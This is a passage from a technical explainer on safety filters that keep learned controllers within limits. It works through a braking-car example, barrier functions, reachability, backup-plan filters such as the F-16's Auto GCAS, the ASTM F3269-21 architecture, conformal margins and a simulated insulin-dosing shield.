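Neither translating the formulas into English nor showing them as decision trees measurably helped people check them, though people preferred the English. This weakens the common argument that people can check a rule because it is in plain words. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people outside the author team.

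The experiment used a game that was new to everyone, mistakes had no serious consequences, and each case combined several conditions, with 17 to 49 symbols. It is therefore weak evidence about how well people can check a single threshold, such as an altitude floor. Participants also had the harder of two checking tasks, predicting whether a limit was sufficient. People did better in an earlier study, reanalysed by Siu and colleagues, in which participants trained in temporal logic judged whether one run satisfied a formula. So people may be reasonably good at checking afterwards whether a system kept a limit, but much worse at predicting whether the limit is sufficient.

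Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several versions of a limit, each with example runs, and asking which version is valid. Reviewers could also look for a run that satisfies every limit and still causes the harm the limits are meant to prevent. Such a run is easy to draw for the tailgating formula, and it exposes the flaw faster than rereading the symbols.

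## Building the filter that enforces the limits

Once people have agreed on a limit, software has to enforce it at every step, even though nobody can predict what the controller will propose next. A car driving straight at a wall is a good example for building this filter because its safe set has a formula and the design fits in a few lines.

### The safe set of a braking car

Let d be the distance to the wall in metres, v the car's speed towards it, and a the hardest braking the car can manage. The action u is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. With a dot for the rate of change per second, the dynamics are

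ḋ = −v and v̇ = u, with u no lower than −a

The car must not touch the wall, so the constraint set is d > 0. Full braking stops the car in v/a seconds. Over that time it averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The safe set is therefore

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a = 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres it is still in the constraint set, but it will hit the wall at 4 m/s even if it brakes fully. A car exactly on the boundary stops with its bumper against the wall, so engineers would measure d to a point slightly in front of the wall.

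Hobbs and colleagues work through the same system with a = 1. A car that starts inside this set and brakes fully never leaves it, which is the property a filter needs. The set is also as large as possible, since every state outside it leads to a collision.

### Switching to the brakes

The simplest filter leaves the controller alone until the car reaches the boundary of the safe set, then brakes fully. Engineers call this design Simplex. A simple, well-tested controller protects the system from a complicated one that performs better. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" to a later paper by Sha.

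The filter has to check the state that the proposed action would lead to, because the present state may be safe when the next one is not. Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, and the car is 26.5 metres from the wall at 20 m/s when the controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². The car could still stop with 1.5 metres to spare. One step later it would be 24.5 metres away at 20.3 m/s and would need 25.8 metres to stop. A filter that checked only the present state would allow the acceleration, and the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even if it then braked fully.

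If the filter checks the next state, it passes only actions that lead to a safe state, and when it rejects an action, full braking can still keep the car safe. But a passenger would find this filter unpleasant, because the car goes from no braking to maximum braking in a single step.

### Capping the acceleration with a barrier function

A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, the obvious choice is the spare distance:

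h = d − v²/(2a)

Its rate of change follows from the dynamics:

ḣ = ḋ − (v/a)·v̇ = −v − v·u/a

A car that holds its speed loses v metres of spare distance every second, and one that brakes fully loses none. To keep the car in the safe set, the filter has to prevent h from falling once it reaches zero. Further inside the set h may fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

ḣ ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Putting in ḣ and solving for u gives, for any moving car,

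u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1)

The filter passes on the controller's acceleration or this cap, whichever is lower. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, the spare distance is 15 metres. With α = 1 per second, the cap is 8 × (15/20 − 1) = −2 m/s², so the car has to brake gently even though it could still wait another 15 metres before braking fully.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. A controller that commands a constant speed v reaches the cap when h falls to v/α, the distance the car covers in 1/α seconds. The table shows the effect on a car whose controller commands a constant 20 m/s.

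| Filter | Distance at which braking starts | Cap at 40 m and 20 m/s | Hardest braking on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, α = 0.5 | 65 m | −5 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 45 m | −2 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² |
| Barrier, α = 2 | 35 m | +4 m/s² | 7.8 m/s² |
| Switching | 25 m | None | 8 m/s² |

A small α gives a comfortable ride but interferes a lot, while a large α makes the filter act more like the switching filter. A large α also requires frequent checks, because the condition limits how fast h falls only at the moment of the check. With a check every 0.1 seconds and any α above 10, the car could use up more than its whole spare distance before the next check.

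When a machine has several controls, such as steering and braking, the software solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Hobbs and colleagues note that this makes the actions vary smoothly but requires more computation.

Finding h is the hard part. The distance d alone would not work because its rate of change, −v, doesn't depend on the action u, so no choice of u can directly enforce a condition on it. Including the term v²/(2a) makes the rate of change of h depend on u. It also keeps the cap at or above −a inside the safe set, so the filter never requires more braking than the car can provide.

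### Computing a safe set that has no formula

Few machines have a safe set that anyone can write down. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes it numerically. It gives every state a value B, the closest the system will come to breaking a limit if it acts as well as possible from now on. If ℓ(x) is the margin at this moment and x′ is the next state, then

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(x′) }

The software divides the state space into a grid and repeats this calculation until the values converge. The safe set contains the states where B ≥ 0. For the car, ℓ is the distance d and the best option is full braking, so B equals d − v²/(2a), the same h as before.

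This method gives the largest possible safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid, so it restricts the controller least. Its drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points. The two aircraft in formation, which have eight state variables, would need 10¹⁶ points, which would take about 40 million gigabytes to store at four bytes each. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes the approach as impractical for systems with many state variables for this reason.

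A neural network can approximate B without a grid. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) trains one from recordings, without a model of the dynamics. A network that outputs the same low number for every state would satisfy the formula above but be useless, so the paper adds a discount factor that rules out such solutions.

The recordings also contain only the actions that someone took. If the recorded drivers never braked harder than 4 m/s², the data don't show that a car at 20 m/s can stop in less than 50 metres. A network that learned from the drivers' average braking would be even more cautious, so Tayal and colleagues weight the training towards the best recorded actions. They report substantially fewer safety violations than with the methods they compared. But their proof of safety assumes that the network has no learning errors, and the finished filter still needs a model of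 the dynamics to calculate how each action changes B. The result is another learned safety score that no reviewer can check line by line.

### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive filter checks only whether the next state is safe, so it does not need to compute the whole safe set. It simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by a fixed backup plan. It passes the action if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in a backup set, a small group of states where the system can remain safely forever. For a car, the plan is to brake until it stops, and the backup set contains the states where it has stopped short of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

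For the braking car, the simulation gives the same answer as the formula. Unlike the formula, it still works if the road slopes or the brakes take time to build up pressure, as long as the simulator includes those effects. When conditions change, engineers can update the simulator's settings without recomputing a safe set.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an untrusted program, such as a neural network, can propose the backup plans, provided that the filter simulates each one before relying on it. If the network fails to find a new safe plan, the machine carries out the rest of the last plan that passed, so the guarantee depends on the simulator rather than the network.

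How much the filter restricts the controller depends on the plan. A car 22 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s can't stop, but it might be able to swerve. A filter whose only plan is to brake would treat that state as unrecoverable. Longer plans can recover the system from more states, but predictions become less accurate further ahead. The software also checks the simulated run only at intervals. At 20 m/s, checks half a second apart are ten metres apart on the road, which is enough to miss a narrow obstacle.

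Goodall's method handles uncertain predictions by assigning them probabilities. A statistical model called a Gaussian process learns the dynamics while the system runs and estimates its own error. The filter accepts a state only if the backup controller has a high enough probability of returning the system to a known safe region within N steps. It limits the chance of failure over a whole run by dividing the permitted risk among the steps, so a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps allows only 0.001% per step. Goodall reports strict compliance with the limits on a set of simulated control tasks. The method assumes that engineers already have a working backup controller and a region in which it keeps the system safe, and obtaining these is a large part of the work.

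### Shields from formal logic

When the system has a finite number of states, software can find the safe set by elimination. For example, the car could be on a track divided into squares. Its speed is the number of squares it moves per step, and it can change speed by one before each move. The software first deletes every state in which the car is in the wall. It then deletes every state from which all possible moves lead to a deleted state, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to delete.

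The first round keeps the state where a car is moving at three squares per step with two free squares before the wall, because the car can slow to two and reach the last free square. On the next step, it can slow only to one, so it hits the wall. The first round therefore deletes the state at the last free square, and the second round deletes the state that led to it. If the car starts at the same speed with three free squares, it can slow to two, then one, then stop, so that state remains. The shield permits any move that leads to a remaining state.

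Such shields can enforce rules about the order of events, which engineers write in temporal logic. For instance, a rule may require the car to stay still after an emergency stop until a person has reset it. To enforce this rule, the software records in each state whether the car is waiting for a reset, which doubles the number of states, and then runs the same elimination. Each further rule of this kind can double the number again.

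The guarantee is exact for the finite model, but a real car's speed isn't limited to whole numbers of squares. Engineers therefore have to include in the model everything the real car could do from anywhere within a square. Using smaller squares makes the model less pessimistic but slows the elimination.

### Choosing a method

A project may combine several of the methods in the table below. For example, reachability produces a safe set, which a switching filter or a barrier function can then enforce.

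| Method | Model it needs | Computing cost | How much it restricts the controller | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a known safe set | A prediction one step ahead, and a set the fallback can maintain | One comparison per step | Only at the boundary, but abruptly | Old or small computers, and fallbacks that people must understand |
| Barrier function | Equations linking each action to h | A small optimisation per step | Starts early, by an amount α sets | Passengers, or actuators that wear |
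| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Full equations | Very high in advance, low in use | Least | A handful of state variables |
| Predictive filter | A simulator accurate for the length of the plan | A simulation per step | Depends on the backup plan | Many state variables, or changing surroundings |
| Logical shield | A finite model that covers the real system | High in advance, low in use | Depends on how coarse the model is | Discrete choices, and rules about order |

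The predictive filter requires the least mathematics. Its logic also applies to language-model agents, where engineers can sometimes simulate the consequences of an action but have no equations for them. The best-known filter in service uses this design.

### The F-16 that recovered itself

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g above the Arizona desert. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

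Auto GCAS is a predictive filter with one backup plan and a human as the controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if its recovery maneuver began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path no longer clears the terrain by that buffer. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Pilots already train to recover this way, and Hobbs and colleagues say this made them more willing to trust the system.

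The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. People turn off a filter that intervenes without cause. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

The team therefore needed a measure of "too early". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so an intervention after the threshold doesn't count as a nuisance. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or switch the system off.

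In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, they rule out a failure rate above about 0.18% with 95% confidence. The F-16 fleet began receiving the system in 2014.

In 2022, the US Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still gave that total. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s, so one of the aircraft carried two. These counts are strong evidence that the filter works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of dives it failed to stop.

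### The components in ASTM F3269-21

Aviation authorities normally require evidence that each piece of flight software is correct, which nobody can yet provide for a large neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes an alternative where the evidence covers the filter instead. It divides the system into five components, and its appendices include worked examples of ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

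| Component | Job | In the braking car | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the system, without full assurance | Neural network | Pilot |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the filter uses them | Compares distance readings from two sensors | Checks for failed subsystems |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the system needs to recover | Calculates h for the next state | Compares the predicted recovery with the terrain |
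| Switch | Selects whose commands take effect | Network or brakes | Pilot or automatic recovery |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Full braking | Roll and 5 g pull |

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write this edition, explain two of its main rules as they stood in draft. The filter's components must meet the assurance level that the controller's job would otherwise require. If a steering error could kill someone, the monitor and the recovery function need evidence appropriate to that risk, but the neural network does not.

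The other rule, coverage, requires the system to have a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it at every operating point. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation there. Suppose the car's radar detects obstacles at up to 80 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop within that distance only from speeds up to 35.8 m/s (129 km/h). It must not drive faster, however good its network is, because the monitor could not detect a wall in time.

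The controller's own output is a less obvious hazard. In the draft diagram, the monitor and the switch received that output directly, and the working group was still debating whether the input manager should check it first. A numerical fault can make a network output the special value "not a number". Computers treat every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value as false, so a filter written as "if the acceleration is above the cap, replace it" would pass the faulty value straight to the motor.

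ASTM presents faster development as one benefit, because a manufacturer can upgrade the controller after certification with little further approval. The standard gives an architecture but leaves the applicant to choose the limits, margins and backup plan.

### No safe action left

A filter can reach a state in which no available action meets its condition, even when the system is in no danger. Suppose an engineer uses a two-second following rule as the barrier function for the braking car, h = d − 2v. On its boundary the filter requires

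u ≤ −v/2

At 20 m/s, that means braking at 10 m/s², but the car can manage only 8. The optimisation therefore has no solution, even though the car is 40 metres from the wall and could stop in 25. The rule is easier to read than v²/(2a), but the car can obey it only below 16 m/s. Tayal and colleagues describe this conflict between hand-made barrier functions and actuator limits as a common obstacle.

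The state can also jump out of the safe set. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 20 m/s, no filter can prevent a collision by braking alone, but full braking reduces the impact speed to 9 m/s. The software needs an explicit instruction for this case, because if it repeats the last valid command when the optimisation fails, it may keep the car at 20 m/s.

Two limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted area. One design handles the more critical limit first, so it avoids the ground even though the aircraft may cross the geofence. Another checks each possible manoeuvre against all the limits at once, which can find a better solution but costs much more to develop. Engineers who use separate filters for separate limits have to set the order of priority beforehand.

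### A fallback that nobody has tested

The fallback controller seldom runs in normal use, so its defects can stay hidden until the emergency it was built for. Suppose the car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the filter's model leaves this out. At 20 m/s, the car travels six metres before it begins to slow, so it needs 31 metres to stop instead of 25. If the filter applies the brakes only 25 metres from the wall, the car hits it at almost 10 m/s. One full-braking test at 20 m/s would have revealed the error.

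Tests of a similar recovery system for the US Marine Corps' older F/A-18 Hornets show what thorough testing involves. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) describes three phases between 2023 and 2025. Pilots first flew 32 flights to check how the system responded to different dives. They then flew 16 over desert and mountains solely to check for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries. The last 16 flights combined everything in realistic manoeuvres, such as shallow strafing runs, and produced only minor anomalies. The most important evidence for a predictive filter is that the aircraft matched or exceeded the model's predicted performance across 177 test points.

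The Hornet also shows why engineers can't copy a fallback from one machine to another unchanged. It has no automatic throttle, so the system can move the control surfaces but cannot add power. Its fallback therefore has to work at whatever thrust the pilot last selected.

### Faulty sensing shared with the controller

A filter gives no protection against an error it shares with the controller. If both use a distance sensor that reads 10% too high, the filter measures 25 metres when the true distance is 22.7. It brakes at the right time for the measured distance, which is too late for the true one, and the car hits the wall at 6 m/s.

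Auto GCAS was effective in 2016 partly because it relied on the aircraft's navigation system and a stored map, which still worked when the pilot was unconscious. But Hobbs and colleagues mention the danger that a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Software therefore checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, and the system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed.

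Neither precaution transfers fully to a driverless car. A range check catches a reading of 5,000 metres, but not one that is 10% too high. Catching the smaller error takes a second sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a radar beside a camera. A filter that switches itself off after a fault is acceptable only if someone can take over, as the pilot of an F-16 normally can if conscious. A driverless car has no one to take over, so it has to slow down and stop when it loses its filter.

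### Chattering at the boundary

A switching filter can alternate rapidly between the controller and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and disturb passengers. The braking car is prone to chatter because full braking keeps h constant, so once the car reaches the boundary, it stays there while it slows down. A distance reading that jitters by a few centimetres can then change the filter's decision at every check. Passengers feel the car switch between full braking and no braking, and each time the controller regains control, the car uses up some of the distance it needs to stop.

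A barrier function avoids most of this because its cap changes gradually. Blending the two sets of commands near the boundary, as the X-62A's filter did, also avoids most of it. The other remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition for release. Auto GCAS has a latch that continues the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The fallback must be able to bring about the release condition. Braking at exactly a never increases h, so if the filter releases the brakes only when h has grown by five metres, the car will stop and stay there until the obstacle moves or a person resets the filter. That may be the right outcome when the obstacle is a wall, but not on a motorway, where a stationary car is a new hazard.

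## Keeping the limits valid when the dynamics change

A safety filter relies on a model of the dynamics, so a change in the dynamics can defeat it just as it defeats a controller. Consider the braking car again, travelling at 20 m/s with a filter that assumes braking of 8 m/s². The filter applies full braking 25 metres from the wall. On a wet road the brakes may manage only 4 m/s², and the car then needs 50 metres. Its speed v at the wall follows from

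v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200

so it hits the wall at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The distance sensor was accurate, the filter did its comparison correctly and the fallback braked as hard as it could. The only error was one number in the model.

A filter that brakes earlier and more gently does somewhat better. The barrier function with α = 1 starts braking at 45 metres, but from about 30 metres it commands more braking than the wet road can provide, and the car hits the wall at almost 10 m/s.

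### Worst case, margin or new estimate

Engineers can correct the filter by assuming the weakest braking they expect, adding a margin based on measured errors, or having the car re-estimate its braking as it drives. The table compares these methods for a car at 20 m/s, including on an icy road.

| What the filter does | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) | Ice (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 8 m/s² | Brakes at 25 m, stops | Hits at 14 m/s | Hits at 17 m/s |
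| Assumes a worst case of 4 m/s² | Brakes at 50 m, stops | Brakes at 50 m, stops | Hits at 14 m/s |
| Adds 3 m, measured on dry roads | Brakes at 28 m, stops | Hits at 13 m/s | Hits at 17 m/s |
| Knows the current braking | Brakes at 25 m, stops | Brakes at 50 m, stops | Brakes at 100 m, stops |

A limit based on the worst case is the easiest to state and check. But it doubles the braking distance the controller must allow on dry roads, and it still fails on a road worse than anyone planned for. A measured margin takes little effort but covers only the kinds of error that occurred during measurement.

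Re-estimating gives the best results in the table, provided the estimate is right and arrives in time. If the car detects the wet road only when it brakes at 25 metres, the estimate comes too late. Ordinary driving provides little information, because gentle braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least 2 m/s². The car therefore needs to test its brakes hard occasionally, or use other evidence such as a rain sensor.

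### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a margin with a stated miss rate. Suppose test drivers make 99 full stops from 20 m/s, and engineers record how many metres each stop took beyond the predicted 25. They are willing to have a margin that is too small for 5% of stops. They sort the errors and take the one at rank

0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95

which is the 95th smallest. If that error is 3 metres, the filter brakes at 28 metres.

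This works for any distribution of errors. If nothing distinguishes the next stop from the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, which has a 5% probability. With fewer than 19 recorded stops, the next error has a more than 5% chance of exceeding even the largest recorded one, so the method gives an infinite margin.

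The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 stops the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set could give a margin that is too small for 8% of future stops. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that takes a higher rank to guard against this. If engineers want 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, its formula requires at least 600 stops.

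Statisticians call the underlying condition exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. A wet stop after 99 dry ones violates it, because its 25-metre error will always be the largest. The 3-metre margin then fails whenever it rains, and the calculation gives no warning. Successive moments of one drive also violate the condition, since each depends on the one before, so a hundred readings from a single stop cannot replace readings from a hundred separate stops.

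### A filter that invalidates its own margin

Exchangeability can fail even if the weather never changes. Engineers measure the model's errors while one controller is running, then use those errors to set the margin in a filter. The filter changes the actions, and the new actions lead to different states where the model may be less accurate, so the errors now depend on the margin.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but its true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so the model has the direction wrong. In the two-second calibration runs, the controller always applies u = −0.3. In reality this raises x, so every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of the runs, so the engineers use 1.34 as the margin.

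The filter then looks for actions that raise x in the model by enough to cover the margin, so it chooses positive values of u, which actually push x down. Every run leaves the safe set, and in every run the model's error exceeds a margin meant to cover 90% of runs. The example shows that a correctly calculated margin can give no protection once a filter acts on it, although few engineers would use a model with the wrong sign.

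Their remedy is to change the margin in rounds, with a budget for how much each change can increase the error. In each round, engineers run the present filter with margin r, collect new errors, and find the conformal value q. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. Suppose r is 2, q comes out at 3 and κ is 0.2. Setting r′ to 3 would not be enough, because the change itself could add 0.2 to the error. The smallest valid choice is 3.25. If q had come out at 1, the margin could fall only to 1.17.

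This gives a guarantee for the next round at the chosen miss rate and confidence. The formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margin settles near a stable value requires it to be below a third. Engineers also have to bound how sharply the real dynamics respond to the state and action, although those dynamics are unknown. The resulting κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so the method suits short tasks better. The guarantee doesn't cover the first round, which needs some other protection.

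The budget also covers only the shift that the filter causes. The proof assumes that the real dynamics stay the same and that the starting states in every round come from the same distribution. If it starts to rain between two rounds, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Adjusting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference drops the exchangeability condition and corrects the margin after each error. Let p be the miss rate that the engineers accept and pₜ the rate that the filter uses at step t. The filter sets its margin to cover a share 1 − pₜ of the errors so far, then updates the rate:

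pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + λ·(p − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers pₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the margin, and a success raises pₜ by 0.01. The adjustments therefore balance at one miss for every four successes.

Whatever the conditions do, the share of misses over T steps can exceed p by at most

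(max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + λ)/(T·λ)

where p₁ is the starting rate. If p₁ is also 0.2, this comes to 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps it is 17 points, so the share of misses could be as high as 37%.

The bound's weakness is that it covers only the long-run average, not the next failure. A car that hits a wall once in a thousand steps still has an excellent average. The rule's margin can also be smallest just when conditions worsen. After a long dry stretch with hardly any errors, pₜ may have climbed close to 1. When it starts to rain, the rule may need about two dozen misses to build a large margin. With ten checks a second at 20 m/s, the car travels nearly 50 metres in that time.

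*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a learned filter in a method called ACoFi. A neural network estimates the safety value of each state from camera images, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Before each action, the filter predicts the safety value that will result. One step later, it compares this prediction with an updated value based on the new image and counts any overestimate as an error. If the predicted value minus the margin is too low, a second learned controller takes over and chooses the action that the network rates safest.

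The test of ACoFi used a simulated car that drives past obstacles to reach goals, with only images as input. The learned safety values were unreliable because the network had learned from a controller that behaved differently. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps in states the network rated unsafe | Steps under the safe controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
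| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 50% misses allowed | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, 20% misses allowed | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 10% misses allowed | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi reduced unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven without using the safe controller much more than the fixed threshold did, so it must have switched at better moments. But both kinds of filter kept the car from reaching most of its goals. The difference in unsafe steps was smaller in an easier task, where a car had to steer around two obstacles while its speed and steering varied at random. With both disturbances, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 out of about 600, and the car still reached every goal.

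These results use the network's own learned values to classify states as unsafe. The guarantee also depends on those values. It bounds how often the task controller's actions lead to a low learned value, but does not directly bound how often the car collides. If the network fails to recognize a hazard, its predictions can match its later estimates perfectly while the car drives into that hazard. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and note that the learned safe controller may itself be unsafe.

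### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A bound on missed hazards does not limit false alarms. A filter that refuses every action meets any such bound, but it also stops the machine from doing its job. Some uncertainty-aware filters come close to refusing every action in unfamiliar surroundings. UNISafe, which Huriot and colleagues compare with their own method, treats states where its model is too uncertain as failures to avoid. This protects against unknown hazards, but it can also keep a robot out of new but harmless places.

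*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) proposed a way to measure how much of this caution is unavoidable. The filters work on a latent, a network's compressed description of an image. Compression can discard information needed to tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. If the latent records a robot's position but not the obstacle beside it, the filter has to treat a clear path and a blocked one alike.

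They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latents and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject an unsafe action only by rejecting everything in its cell, so to reject every recorded unsafe action, it must also reject at least those 300 safe ones.

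Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filter designs for a robot that navigates by camera. All three had the same conformal limit on accepted hazards.

- A classifier learned to recognise hazards from the latent of an existing world model, the network that the robot uses to predict what will happen next.
- The world model itself learned from the safety labels, along with its usual training.
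- A separate encoder learned from the safety labels alone and ran beside the unchanged world model.

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals. This is probably because training a network to predict the next latent does little to make it keep a small obstacle that rarely affects the prediction. A second encoder can recover information the first discarded, but it can't recover what the camera missed because of mud on the lens.

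The overlap depends on cell size and on which actions were recorded, so it is useful for comparing designs on the same data but means little as an absolute figure. A trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer actions than the overlap suggests. The limit on accepted hazards still assumes exchangeability, which means that hazards met in use must resemble those used to set the threshold.

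### Re-estimating the dynamics with basis functions

A margin compensates for a wrong model, but a filter can also correct the model. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between runs. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of basis functions:

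xₜ₊₁ ≈ b₁·g₁(xₜ, uₜ) + … + b_k·g_k(xₜ, uₜ)

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks trained beforehand on recorded runs. In use, they stay fixed and only the weights b₁ to b_k change. The software finds these weights by least squares, choosing those that best reproduce the robot's recent movements. This is fast because it requires solving only k equations. The one-gain loop is the simplest case, where u is the only basis function for the change in the state and b is its weight.

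The controller and the shield both receive the weights, so both adapt. When the robot is well clear of every hazard, the shield lets the controller act freely. Near a hazard, the shield draws several candidate actions from the controller, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts an adaptive conformal margin from the predicted distance to the hazard. If any candidates still have a positive distance, the shield picks at random among the best of them. Otherwise it takes the least bad one.

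In training, Kwon and colleagues drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from a range of 0.3 to 1.7. In the hardest tests, they used only values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. Their method had to infer these hidden properties, while the six safe-learning algorithms they compared it with received the true values. It still generally achieved a better balance of reward and safety across two robots and four tasks. Part of the advantage came from a change in training that discourages actions with a high long-term safety cost.

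The full check ran when the robot came close enough to a hazard to need it, which was on 7 to 29% of steps, depending on the task. The shield changed an action less often than that. Episodes took 5 to 45% longer to compute.

Their theorem bounds the long-run share of steps that break the safety limit by

δ + ε·(1 − δ)

where δ is the accepted miss rate of the predictions, set at 2% in the experiments, and ε is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. The theorem says only that ε lies between 0 and 1. If a safe action is always available, the bound is 2%. If none is available on one step in ten, the bound rises to 11.8%, and at ε = 1 it allows a violation on every step.

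This unspecified term is likely to grow when the dynamics change for the worse. A car 40 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s has many safe actions on a dry road but none on a wet one. Poor predictions also widen the margin, so fewer actions pass. Kwon and colleagues tested how many candidates the shield should consider. On one task, the violation rate varied between 1.6% and 2.4% with no clear pattern, compared with 1.7% for the original controller. They attribute the irregularity mainly to prediction errors.

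The shield is also weak at the start of each run, because it spends the first 100 steps collecting errors and applies no conformal margin until it has them. A robot that starts beside a hazard is therefore least protected during those steps, when the shield has little data on the robot's dynamics.

### Insulin for patients the controller has never met

The most detailed test of a shield under changed dynamics is a diabetes study, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026). It uses a simulator of how the body absorbs food and responds to insulin. Every five minutes, a controller can recommend a dose of insulin or something to eat. The goal is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the main score is time in range, the percentage of time the patient spends there. Low glucose is more immediately dangerous than high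 glucose.

They trained controllers with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, for three forms of treatment (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. Each controller learned from a single simulated patient. It then treated nine others for a week each, with no further training. The new patients differed in traits the controller could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

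Seven of the eight algorithms kept the patient they had learned from in range 83 to 89% of the time, but this fell to between 74 and 78% on the new patients. The eighth failed in training, reaching only 37% even on its own patient, so it had little performance to lose. As in the clinic with four sensitive patients, meeting a safety limit in training was weak evidence that an algorithm would meet it for patients who respond differently.

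The group then added a shield, without retraining the controllers. Its limits are short enough for a clinician to read.

| Glucose now | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Recommends about 15 g of carbohydrate and blocks insulin |
| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Pauses its predictive check and leaves the decision to the controller |
| 80 mg/dL or more | Predicts glucose for each likely action, and discourages any that would take it below 80 or too close to 180 |

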